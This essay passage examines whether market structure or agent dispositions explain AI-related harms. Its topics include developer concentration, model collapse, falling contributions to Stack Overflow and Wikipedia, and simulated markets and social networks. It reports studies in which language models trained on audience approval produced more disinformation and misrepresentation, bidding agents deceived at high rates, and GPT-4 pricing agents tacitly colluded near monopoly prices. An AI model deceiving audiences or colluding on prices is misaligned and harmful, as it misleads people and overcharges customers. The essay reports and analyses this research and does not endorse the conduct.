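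The terms differed, however. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, whereas Google was only a preferred provider for Anthropic. Exclusive deals do more to keep rivals out, so the difference matters for concentration. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects thousands of public documents about ties between AI organisations, including an April 2026 report that the Microsoft partnership was no longer exclusive. A cloud company could evidently invest in a developer without exclusivity, and Microsoft later continued its partnership without it. Exclusivity may have ended because OpenAI gained bargaining power or because Microsoft feared regulators, and public reports are a poor guide to which. For example, Cen and colleagues note that in February 2026 one press report put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to 100 billion dollars and another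 put it at roughly 20 billion.

Takeovers fit a structural explanation better. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid 650 million dollars to license its technology. That same year Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Three buyers with different managers each absorbed a competitor in the same way, without formally buying it, at a time when authorities were watching acquisitions closely. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the start-ups' owners had realised how fast the cost of staying competitive was rising. Yet Mistral and Cohere, which were also much smaller than the leaders, still appear as separate companies among the fifteen best-connected organisations in Cen and colleagues' data. We would need to know what offers they turned down to tell whether their founders were more stubborn or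 their finances were better.

Dispositions have the clearest role in the founding of new developers. Former members of OpenAI founded two of the top five developers in Korinek and Vipra's September 2024 ranking. Anthropic's founders left because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction, and Elon Musk, who started xAI, had co-founded OpenAI. Without their founders' disagreements with OpenAI, the two companies might not exist. It is harder to say whether there would then be fewer leading developers. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market, but very few people can spend that much. If only two or three of them are interested, their personal ambitions affect how many firms there are as well as which ones.

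### Comparisons that could decide it

The OECD paper *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) reports that concentrated research and concentrated sales tend to go together. Either costs or choices could produce this correlation, so it can't show which is responsible. Ellickson's method is better because he compared many markets with different firms in them, but it is hard to apply to frontier models, which developers sell worldwide. Even the United States and China can't be compared as separate markets. Chinese developers have often published their models' weights, while the leading American developers have mostly kept theirs closed, but American companies can download the Chinese models, so a choice made in one country changes competition in both.

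Specialised applications offer a more promising test. A company that adapts a model for hospitals, law firms or tax offices pays a new fixed cost for each field, and the fields have different suppliers and different numbers of customers. Researchers could compare fields with similar costs. If each field had four or five main suppliers, regardless of its size or which companies supplied it, companies' choices would add little to the explanation. If the number of suppliers depended mainly on whether the leading developer had signed an exclusive contract in that field, costs alone would not explain the concentration. Researchers could also compare national markets for such products where language or law keeps foreign suppliers out.

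A policy change by a single company offers another test. When a developer stops publishing its weights, researchers can see whether prices rise and newcomers give up, or whether another open model takes its place within months. They would have to consider whether the developer changed course because the market was already changing. The cost account also needs a deadline, because without one its defenders could explain any number of developers by saying that the shake-out was still to come. They could estimate from customers' behaviour how strongly demand responds to quality, calculate how many frontier developers the market can support, and publish that number in advance, with a date by which they expect the shake-out.

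## Whether information degrades without anyone intending it

Public information could get worse even if nobody wanted it to. New AI models may pick up errors from the output of older ones, people may stop contributing to the sites where they used to share what they know, and competition for attention may reward false or inflammatory messages. But some people spread falsehoods on purpose, and a single AI model can mislead millions of people just because it often gets things wrong. We need to know more about people's and AI models' dispositions to explain some of these processes than to explain others.

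### Models that learn from models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", which can happen when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Rare content disappears first, and later generations produce output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

A simple example with a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, shows the effect. Suppose we measure the heights of 100 people, estimate the mean and variance, and draw 100 invented heights from the fitted curve. We discard the real heights, fit a new curve to the invented ones, and repeat. If we estimate the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, the estimate is on average slightly too low, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With n samples,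 the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n in each generation. When n is 100, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each generation, and about 37 per cent of it is left after 100 generations.

Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays the same, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still goes to zero. This happens because chance errors multiply. A variance that rises by 50 per cent and then falls by 50 per cent ends at 75 per cent of its starting value. After enough generations, almost every series of curves has lost nearly all its variance, and a few with enormous variances keep the average up.

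Words can disappear too. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often each word occurs in a huge collection of text, and generates a new collection of the same size. A word that occurred once in the original has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the copy. For a word that occurred ten times, the chance is about one in 22,000. Once a word is gone, no later model can learn it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Since developers train on trillions of words, collapse from sampling error alone could be very slow. Real models also make other errors because of limited capacity and imperfect training.

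Shumailov and colleagues further trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text written by the previous one. When later generations received none of the original articles, they became clearly worse at predicting real text. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the model produced a confused passage about basilicas after one generation and a passage about translation into more than 100 languages by the fifth. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

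In the height example, the variance shrinks no matter who fits the curves or what they hope to achieve, so we can explain the loss without knowing anyone's dispositions. But this explanation does assume that someone throws away the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, think it more realistic that data accumulate than that new data replace old. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so even the "real" data were machine-generated. When the previous model's output replaced the stories, the models got worse from one generation to the next. When the output was added to the stories, the models stayed as good as before or improved. Accumulation protected image models less well. Their errors still grew slowly, and the faces they generated still varied in gender but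 no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

The mathematics is clearest for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship. If new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times the first generation's error. If data accumulate, the second generation adds at most a quarter as much error as the first, the third at most a ninth, and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider what happens if developers discard the original data but generate a larger synthetic set each time. The total error is then about five times the first generation's after 100 generations, and it grows without limit.

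Accumulation limits the damage but does not remove it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and synthetic data does worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that larger synthetic samples in each round slow the collapse but require more computation. Developers also unintentionally train on text from one another's models, which is the subject of *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025). A company that kept careful records of its own model's output could still pick up errors from its competitors' models.

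None of these results shows how much of the web is machine-written, and the web probably lies between replacement and accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and its third on 15 trillion, which suggests accumulation. But the human share can shrink even as the total grows. Suppose people and machines each write half of this year's new text, and machines then double their output every year while people write as much as before. After three years, people would write only a ninth of the new text. A developer that trained mainly on recent pages would then be close to the replacement case, but it could avoid this by keeping its archives in the training data.

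Developers have a selfish reason to keep those archives, since a company whose model gets worse loses customers. If we assume only that firms want profit, we should expect them to prevent the worst kind of collapse, provided they can tell human text from machine text. People who fill the web with machine-written pages have no such reason to hold back, because the harm falls on whoever trains the next model. They are in much the same position as the firms in the layoff model.

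### Fewer questions and fewer visits

A chatbot can also weaken public information by being useful. When a programmer posts a question on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, thousands of people may later read the reply. If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets an answer faster, but nobody else sees it.

María del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 per cent relative to the other sites, which they regard as a lower bound on the effect. Experienced and inexperienced users cut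 back by similar amounts, and the quality of posts did not change significantly.

This design rules out causes that affected all the sites equally, such as a general loss of interest in forums, but not causes specific to one site. For instance, Stack Overflow's management was in conflict with its volunteer moderators in 2023. The war in Ukraine may also have reduced activity on the Russian site, which would make the estimate too small.

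Readers also seem to be leaving. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. However, summaries appeared more often for long searches and for questions, and people who want a quick answer might have clicked less even without one.

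Wikipedia had about 8 per cent fewer human visits over several months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025). The foundation attributed the fall to AI answers and to young people's preference for social video, but did not say how much each contributed. It had also just improved its methods for identifying automated visits, which makes the two years harder to compare.

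Most people prefer a quick answer to a slow one, and that is enough to explain why readers click less, since anyone with that preference might stop at the summary. Predicting how the number of contributors will change requires knowing more about the readers. Suppose one in 1,000 readers of an encyclopedia goes on to edit it. If 8 per cent of readers leave at random, the encyclopedia will gain 8 per cent fewer new editors. If those who leave only wanted to check a date, it may lose hardly any. The prediction therefore depends on how dispositions are distributed among readers, but not on who the individual readers are. On Stack Overflow the losses were spread fairly evenly across levels of experience, but people of equal experience can still differ in how willing they are to help strangers.

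Fewer posts and visits also don't prove that information has become worse. A programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot has lost nothing, and the public loses only if posting her question would have produced knowledge that chatbots lack. That loss is most likely for new subjects. An archive of human text can protect models from collapse, but it contains nothing about a programming language that someone invents next year. If programmers discuss that language only with chatbots, later models will have very little human text about it to learn from.

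### Training on an audience's approval

Competition for attention can change what an AI model is disposed to do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three kinds of competition, in which two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. An audience of twenty simulated people, all run on another language model, chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained each model on the versions most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments on the messages.

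Training made the messages more successful. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained Qwen 57.5 per cent of the time, and Llama's campaign statements won 54.9 per cent of their contests. El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for harmful content and had people check its accuracy. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after this training.

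| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78. Both models had been instructed to be truthful.

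Some of the figures in the abstract make the effects look larger than they are. The 188.6 per cent increase in social media disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The abstract also combines results from different models. For example, it reports Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes alongside Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

It is also unclear how much the dishonesty helped. Qwen's sales pitches won barely more than half their contests after training, although misrepresentation increased by 40 to 57 per cent, depending on the method. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation decreased. El and Zou found that real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains were not due only to the simulated audience. But this test covered one model and one task, and it measured which pitch people preferred,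 not whether the pitches deceived them.

Whether structure or disposition explains the dishonesty depends on the question. When we ask why a model misrepresents more products than it used to, we are asking about its new disposition, and the answer is that El and Zou rewarded it for pleasing an audience. But that disposition is part of the explanation for why a particular customer read a false claim about silicone. If the competition ended tomorrow, the disposition would remain, and the model would go on making such claims until someone retrained it.

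If the reward is a sufficient explanation, it should have a similar effect on any model. Four of the five problems became more common in both models, which is some evidence that it does. Disinformation on social media is harder to interpret. The two models' rates of it were far apart before training and close together afterwards, so the audience's approval may push every model towards a similar level. But the other problems show little sign of this, and two models are too few to tell.

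A model can also change without an explicit reward. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), some agents came to use fewer tokens and give less accurate answers, although the experimenters neither told them how payment worked nor gave them feedback. Alchian's drivers likewise ended up on the road with petrol stations without knowing where the stations were.

However, competition does not cause all the deception in such experiments. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents that bid against one another already had deception rates above 84 per cent before they had any chance to adapt. Explicit permission to deceive increased the amount of deception in GPT-5's bids but did not improve agents' chances of winning. Because the tendency to deceive was present from the start, we would have to look for its causes in the models' earlier training.

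A market's rules can also affect how much the same kind of agent deceives. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared two simulated markets, one where sellers had reputations and one that added warrants as a further safeguard. Deception was lower with warrants when the platform charged fees or sellers were in financial distress. In a price war, the pressure closest to ordinary competition, deception was similar in both markets (8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, on a measure that varied widely between runs).

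### Changing the platform and changing its users

Competition for attention could also degrade a platform without anyone retraining its users. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a simple social network of 500 AI agents, with personalities based on respondents to a large American election survey. The agents could post, repost and follow one another. By the end, only about 8 per cent of follower links crossed party lines. The top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and the top tenth of posts received 90 per cent of reposts. More partisan users tended to have more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

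Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms. Showing posts chronologically made attention much more equal. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if all users have the same number and close to 1 if one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But this did not reduce segregation, and it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. A feed that favoured constructive posts raised cross-party links to about 13 per cent, but made attention slightly less equal. Hiding follower counts or users' biographies changed little.

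Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problem may lie in the platform's basic design. Users repost what provokes them, reposts attract followers, and those followers determine what spreads next. They describe their basic platform as having no recommendation algorithm, although half of each feed consisted of popular posts by people the user didn't follow. The segregation persisted when they stopped selecting posts by popularity, which supports their argument on that point.

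*From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, a later paper that Törnberg co-wrote (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos 2026), is evidence against a purely structural explanation. The researchers kept the platform the same and changed the agents. The original descriptions included details such as the agent's party label (for instance, strong Democrat), how it had voted, and which politicians and groups it loved or hated. The researchers removed these details step by step but kept the agent's general ideology and the issues it cared about. Without the lists of loves and hates, the network remained about as segregated as before. Once they also removed the party label, many more links crossed party lines. After they removed the vote too, the proportion of cross-party links approached the 21.5 per cent that other researchers had found among American state legislators on Twitter. Removing the same information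 only from the agents' public profiles had little effect.

In this simulation, segregation fails the replacement test, because it largely disappears when agents with different dispositions use the same platform. Real users may be more partisan than the edited agents or less partisan than the original ones, and no version matched all the real-world figures. The inequality of attention may still have a structural explanation, since a different feed greatly reduced it. Michailidis and colleagues measured other outcomes, so their results don't show whether different agents would also reduce that inequality.

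In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,835 agents to different feeds of 40 posts each. With an ordinary feed, 1.1 per cent of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows went to verified news. The share rose to 7.6 per cent when news replaced two posts at random positions in each feed, and to 40.8 per cent when the two news posts were at or near the top. The agents' age, gender and education made far less difference.

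Agents were randomly assigned to feeds, so the feeds must explain nearly all of the difference between the groups. But the same language model ran every agent, and Li and colleagues varied only the agents' names and demographic details. The experiment therefore could not show what strongly partisan agents or agents with no interest in news would do. To compare the influence of users and feeds, researchers would have to vary both in one simulation and then check the result against real users.

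### Lies and mistakes

Deliberate disinformation needs a different kind of explanation. Suppose a government pays for 10,000 false articles about an election in a neighbouring country. Cheap language models help explain why there were 10,000 articles instead of 100, but not why they all attacked the same candidate, why they appeared in the month before the vote, or why other governments with the same technology published none. To explain those facts, we need to know what the government wanted. A government with no interest in the election would not have paid for the articles.

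Structure can explain more when there are many potential liars. As with the fake reviews, we then need to know how many people are willing to lie at a given price, but not who they are.

An AI model's ordinary mistakes involve no intention to deceive, but they too depend on a disposition. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent.

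If people asked such assistants a million questions about the news every day, and a fifth of the answers were seriously inaccurate, there would be 200,000 bad answers a day. This harm is just the sum of the harms from individual answers, and we need the dispositions of particular models to explain it, because the error rate depended heavily on the model. Gemini's answers had significant problems 76 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as those of any other assistant, so a user could have avoided many of these problems by switching.

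Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for their audience, which gives them an interest in the result. These figures are also from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced the models. But the form of the explanation stays the same, since researchers can measure a new error rate and do the same multiplication.

Mistakes can do more harm together than they would separately if many services use the same model. Hacker and colleagues treat this as a distinct systemic risk because a flaw in the model affects hundreds of applications at once. A reader who checks one application's answer against another's may get the same mistake twice and become more confident in it.

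### Telling the causes apart

We can't tell from the total amount of false information how much each of these processes contributes, because all of them could increase it. But they should affect different subjects. If models are getting worse because they learn from machine-written text, the damage should appear first in subjects that are rarely written about, including ones where nobody gains from a falsehood. If the main problem is that people have stopped contributing, the damage should be mostly limited to new subjects.

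The direction of the errors would also help identify their cause. A model that is merely careless should understate a product's qualities about as often as it exaggerates them, while a model trained on customers' approval should mostly exaggerate. Deliberate disinformation should favour the same side on many unrelated sites, and there should be more of it before elections. Errors specific to one model should change for all its users as soon as the developer updates it.

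Companies could run better experiments than outsiders can. Google could hide AI summaries for a random sample of searches, which would remove the main weakness of Pew's comparison. Developers could run the same honesty tests before and after training a model on users' approval, and publish the results. To test for model collapse, researchers would need to sample the web regularly, estimate how much of each sample was machine-written, and train otherwise identical models on older and newer samples.

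Even good experiments might not give each cause a fixed share of the harm. Suppose a site contains 100 false claims. Ending the competition for attention would remove 40 of them, and bringing back lost contributors would also remove 40. Doing both would remove only 60, because the contributors would have corrected 20 of the claims that competition encouraged. Competition accounts for 40 claims if we end it first, but only 20 if we bring back the contributors first. Researchers should therefore report the effect of removing each cause alone and of removing them together.

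## Experiments that replace the agents

Researchers can run the replacement test directly in a laboratory or a computer simulation by changing only the agents. Some outcomes stay the same under almost any replacement, while others change when researchers reword one sentence of an agent's instructions.

### Traders who bid at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on trading by computer programs, Shyam Sunder began teaching a course on such programs at Carnegie Mellon University. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a market he ran there in 1989 with twelve traders, mostly business students. Each of the six sellers had a private cost for every unit (one could supply a first unit for 34 dollars and a second for 46), and each of the six buyers had a private value for every unit. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers call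 out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Economic theory predicted a price between 82 and 86 dollars, where supply equals demand. None of the traders knew this, but prices soon settled in the low eighties.

Sunder then replaced the students with programs they had written. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students traded by hand. Prices began near 100 dollars and settled in the predicted range, although they fluctuated more. Finally, he and his colleague Dan Gode filled the market with twelve copies of a program whose strategy was one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and didn't learn, but prices still came close to the predicted range.

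The traders also achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found none. They concluded in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

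A small example shows how market rules can substitute for intelligent traders. Suppose a seller has one item that cost her 40 dollars, and two buyers value it at 100 and 70. The possible gain is 60 if the first buyer gets it and 30 if the second does. All three name random prices within their limits, and repeat this until the higher bid at least matches the asking price. The first buyer gets the item in 82 per cent of trades because he can bid more, and the average gain is 91 per cent of the maximum. In Sunder's own simple model, efficiency never falls below about 80 per cent, even with an unlimited number of traders who ought not to trade.

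The market stays efficient when random programs replace the students, but only if the programs can't trade at a loss. When Gode and Sunder tried random traders that would accept a loss, prices did not converge and more of the gains from trade were lost. Sunder considers the no-loss rule so weak that it is almost the same as a budget limit, which would make it part of the market's structure. But he also says that traders need the judgement to avoid losses, which sounds like a disposition. An experimenter can enforce the rule in a classroom, but AI developers whose investors cover their losses can break it for years.

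### The total and how traders divide it

Efficiency measures the traders' total gain, not how it is divided among them. In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Cliff and Bruten showed that random traders can miss the predicted price by a wide margin when the supply and demand curves have different shapes, and that the error can be calculated in advance. They called Gode and Sunder's result an artefact of the experiment's design.

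Suppose ten buyers each value an item at 150 dollars, and eleven sellers can each supply one for 50. One seller won't make a sale, so competition among sellers should push the price down to about 50. Random traders don't compete in this way. Their bids range from 0 to 150 and their asking prices from 50 to 200, so they can trade at any price between 50 and 150, and the average is near 100. Each trade creates a gain of 100 whatever the price, so the market is perfectly efficient once all ten buyers have bought. But the buyers keep only about half of that gain, when competition should have given them nearly all of it.

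Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a slightly cleverer trader that adjusts its profit margin after watching other traders' offers. These traders produced prices much closer to those that people reach. So to explain the price, we need to assume that traders learn, though the learning can be very simple. In *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, Ladley (2012) points out that learning makes it harder to tell what the market's rules contributed. When traders are completely random, any order in the results must come from those rules.

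Other results that Ladley reviews also suggest that the structural explanation covers only some outcomes. Human traders' profits moved slightly closer to predicted profits from day to day, but random traders' profits did not, so memory or strategy probably caused the improvement. In another experiment, efficiency dropped when random traders traded in several linked markets at once. For harms from AI, it therefore matters whether the complaint is that a market wastes resources or that it overcharges customers, because traders' intelligence can be irrelevant to the first and important to the second, even in the same auction.

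Models of random trading have also done well on data from real markets. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested a model of random orders on data from the London Stock Exchange. According to Ladley, it accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76 per cent of the variance in how fast prices wandered. However, they first had to estimate from the data how often traders placed and cancelled orders, so the model leaves out why traders act but still relies on a summary of their behaviour.

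### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two sellers that, unlike random traders, responded to each other. Each firm used a program to set its prices through Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

Each program can choose among 15 prices and remembers what both firms charged in the last period. It keeps a table with an estimate of how much each price will earn in the long run after each pair of previous prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. At first it picks prices at random. As time passes, it more and more often picks the one with the highest estimate. After each period it updates the entry it has just used:

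new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on future profits. No term in the rule represents the rival's interests or an agreement, and the programs can't communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 per cent is what the two firms would earn as a monopoly. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and rate of experimentation, and average profits were always between 70 and 90 per cent. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

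Such retaliation can make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose each firm earns 10 a period at the high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 16 once, but the rival then matches the cut, and both earn 6 from then on. Compared with keeping the high price, the firm gains 6 now and loses 4 in every later period. If it discounts future profit by a factor of δ per period, the later losses are worth 4δ/(1 − δ) now, and undercutting is profitable only if δ is below 0.6.

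When Calvano and colleagues reduced their programs' discount factor, δ, from 0.95 to 0.35, profits above the competitive level fell from over 80 per cent of the monopoly gain to 16 per cent. Rounding to the nearest of the 15 available prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. Programs without memory, which cannot retaliate, also earned little more than competitive profits. High prices thus persist when a patient program is replaced by another that learns at a different speed, but not when the replacement is impatient or memoryless.

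A firm's position may make it patient, although an individualist can fairly call patience a disposition. A company that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and changes its prices daily values tomorrow's profit at about 99.99 per cent of today's. Its owners would have to be extremely impatient for this discount factor to fall below 0.6. Memory is also easy to obtain, since Amazon lets sellers query current and past prices. In a market where everyone can see prices and change them daily, most profit-seeking firms would meet the conditions for collusion, but they would still need software that learns to use those conditions.

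High prices do not always come from retaliation. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more than far-sighted programs did. These programs probably failed to learn their most profitable strategy. Customers face high prices in either case, but firms have a reason to replace only the software that makes mistakes, so selection may remove that cause of high prices while leaving profitable collusion in place.

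The main practical doubt is that the programs learn slowly. In a typical set-up they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is more than 2,300 years for a firm that changes its price daily and about 590 days for one that changes it every minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices begin to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program experiment with real customers for long.

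### The same market with language models

Language models avoid this delay because their developers have already trained them on other material. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in nearly the same simulated market. In each period, each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also a program.

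Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that profit mattered most. The other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but much further with the first, where they sometimes exceeded what a monopolist would choose and total profits came close to the monopoly level. The extra sentence gave the agents no new information, because agents that hadn't received it also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more.

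Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, so the wording hardly helps explain that, but it matters a great deal for explaining why prices came so close to the monopoly level. The sellers' costs and customers were the same both times, so only the agents' conduct can account for the difference. A company might never guess that this sentence affects its prices, so explaining an outcome may require knowing an agent's disposition even when its owner did not choose that disposition.

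To find out how the wording had this effect, Fish and colleagues returned the simulation to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue, an experiment that nobody can do with human managers. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars can raise prices. It is weaker evidence of how much of the original increase this concern explains, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, though some of the others may have expressed the same concern in different words. Fish and colleagues call this concern a contributing factor, which seems about right.

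GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, for firms that use different kinds of pricing agents, and when demand is noisy or favours one firm. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one model caused the high prices. However, the same team ran these checks. The agents' main instruction was also always to maximise long-run profit, so we can learn little from the checks about a market where one seller mainly wants to grow, or where an owner thinks the going price is unfair.

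Real managers do differ in such ways. Fish and colleagues describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu, who asked managers about their pricing and then looked at what they did. Managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Those with weaker skills overestimated what they would gain by undercutting competitors, started more price wars and made less profit. If companies replace both kinds of manager with similar software, one source of low prices may disappear.

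### A bias that no agent showed alone

In the pricing experiments, the researchers already knew which outcome to look for, but populations of agents can also settle on an outcome that researchers could not predict by testing a single agent. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play a naming game. At each meeting, two agents each picked a name from a list, and both gained if the names matched. Each agent had a record of its own recent meetings but no information about the rest of the population. After many meetings, the whole population used the same name. Some names won more often than expected by chance, even when agents tested alone showed no preference among them.

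Testing an agent on its own shows what it chooses before it has met any others, but not what it does after a failed match, which is also a disposition. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a bias can arise from the interaction rather than from the agents' dispositions.

An invented example shows how such a tendency, even if it is slight and appears only after a disagreement, can make one result almost certain for the whole group. Suppose 24 agents choose between names A and B, and each is equally likely to pick either when tested alone. Half start with A and half with B. Whenever two agents disagree, both leave the meeting with the same name, which is A with probability p = 0.55 and B with probability q = 0.45. The probability that everyone ends up with A is then 1/(1 + (q/p)¹²), which is 92 per cent. With 100 agents, again split evenly at the start, it is over 99.99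 per cent.

A researcher could easily miss the leaning. She would have to think of testing agents with a failed match in their memory, and then observe nearly 800 disagreements to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 55 per cent from 50 at the usual significance level.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and that nobody could deduce from the parts alone. By this definition, whether the bias in the example is emergent depends on what counts as knowing the parts. Nobody could deduce the bias from the agents' first choices alone, but someone who also knew how pairs resolve a disagreement could calculate it exactly. The interaction explains why a single name takes over and why a small leaning becomes so large, but the agents' disposition explains why that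 name is A, so the bias is not purely collective.

Researchers could test this account on real models by recording how a model chooses after every kind of short history, using those choices to predict what a population of its copies will do, and comparing the prediction with an actual run. If the two agreed, the collective bias would come from tendencies each copy already had. If not, something else in the interaction, such as longer histories, must have contributed. Researchers could also change the model while keeping the same pattern of meetings. If a different name won, that would point to the model's dispositions, but if the same name won with many unrelated models, that would suggest that the game or the list of names favours it.

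### Ten employers and one model

All the agents in the naming game can be copies of one model, which makes the dispute about dispositions harder to state. A human manager's habits belong to one person, but when ten companies use the same model, its habits are a feature of each agent and also of the whole deployment ecosystem, as a shared power supply would be.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all ten reject her about once in ten million cases. If they all use the same model and it gives each of them the same answer about her, all ten reject her 20 per cent of the time. She receives two wrongful rejections on average in either case, so an auditor who examined one employer at a time would find no difference. Her risk of being shut out of every job depends on how often the employers' errors coincide.

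Replacing one employer's model with an independent reviewer of the same accuracy reduces a qualified applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten employers from 20 to 4 per cent, because she gets a second chance. If all ten instead switch to a different shared model that also errs 20 per cent of the time, the chance stays at 20 per cent, but different people may be rejected. This resembles Garfinkel's class with a single A. The error rate and the fact that employers share a model explain how many qualified people are shut out, but explaining why a particular woman was shut out requires knowing what that model tends to get wrong.

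*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compared how often several systems all fail the same person with how often they would if their errors were independent. It found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Two employers might therefore buy products from different vendors and still reject the same applicant.

There is evidence of something similar in language models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. The overlap in errors was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, including models from different providers.

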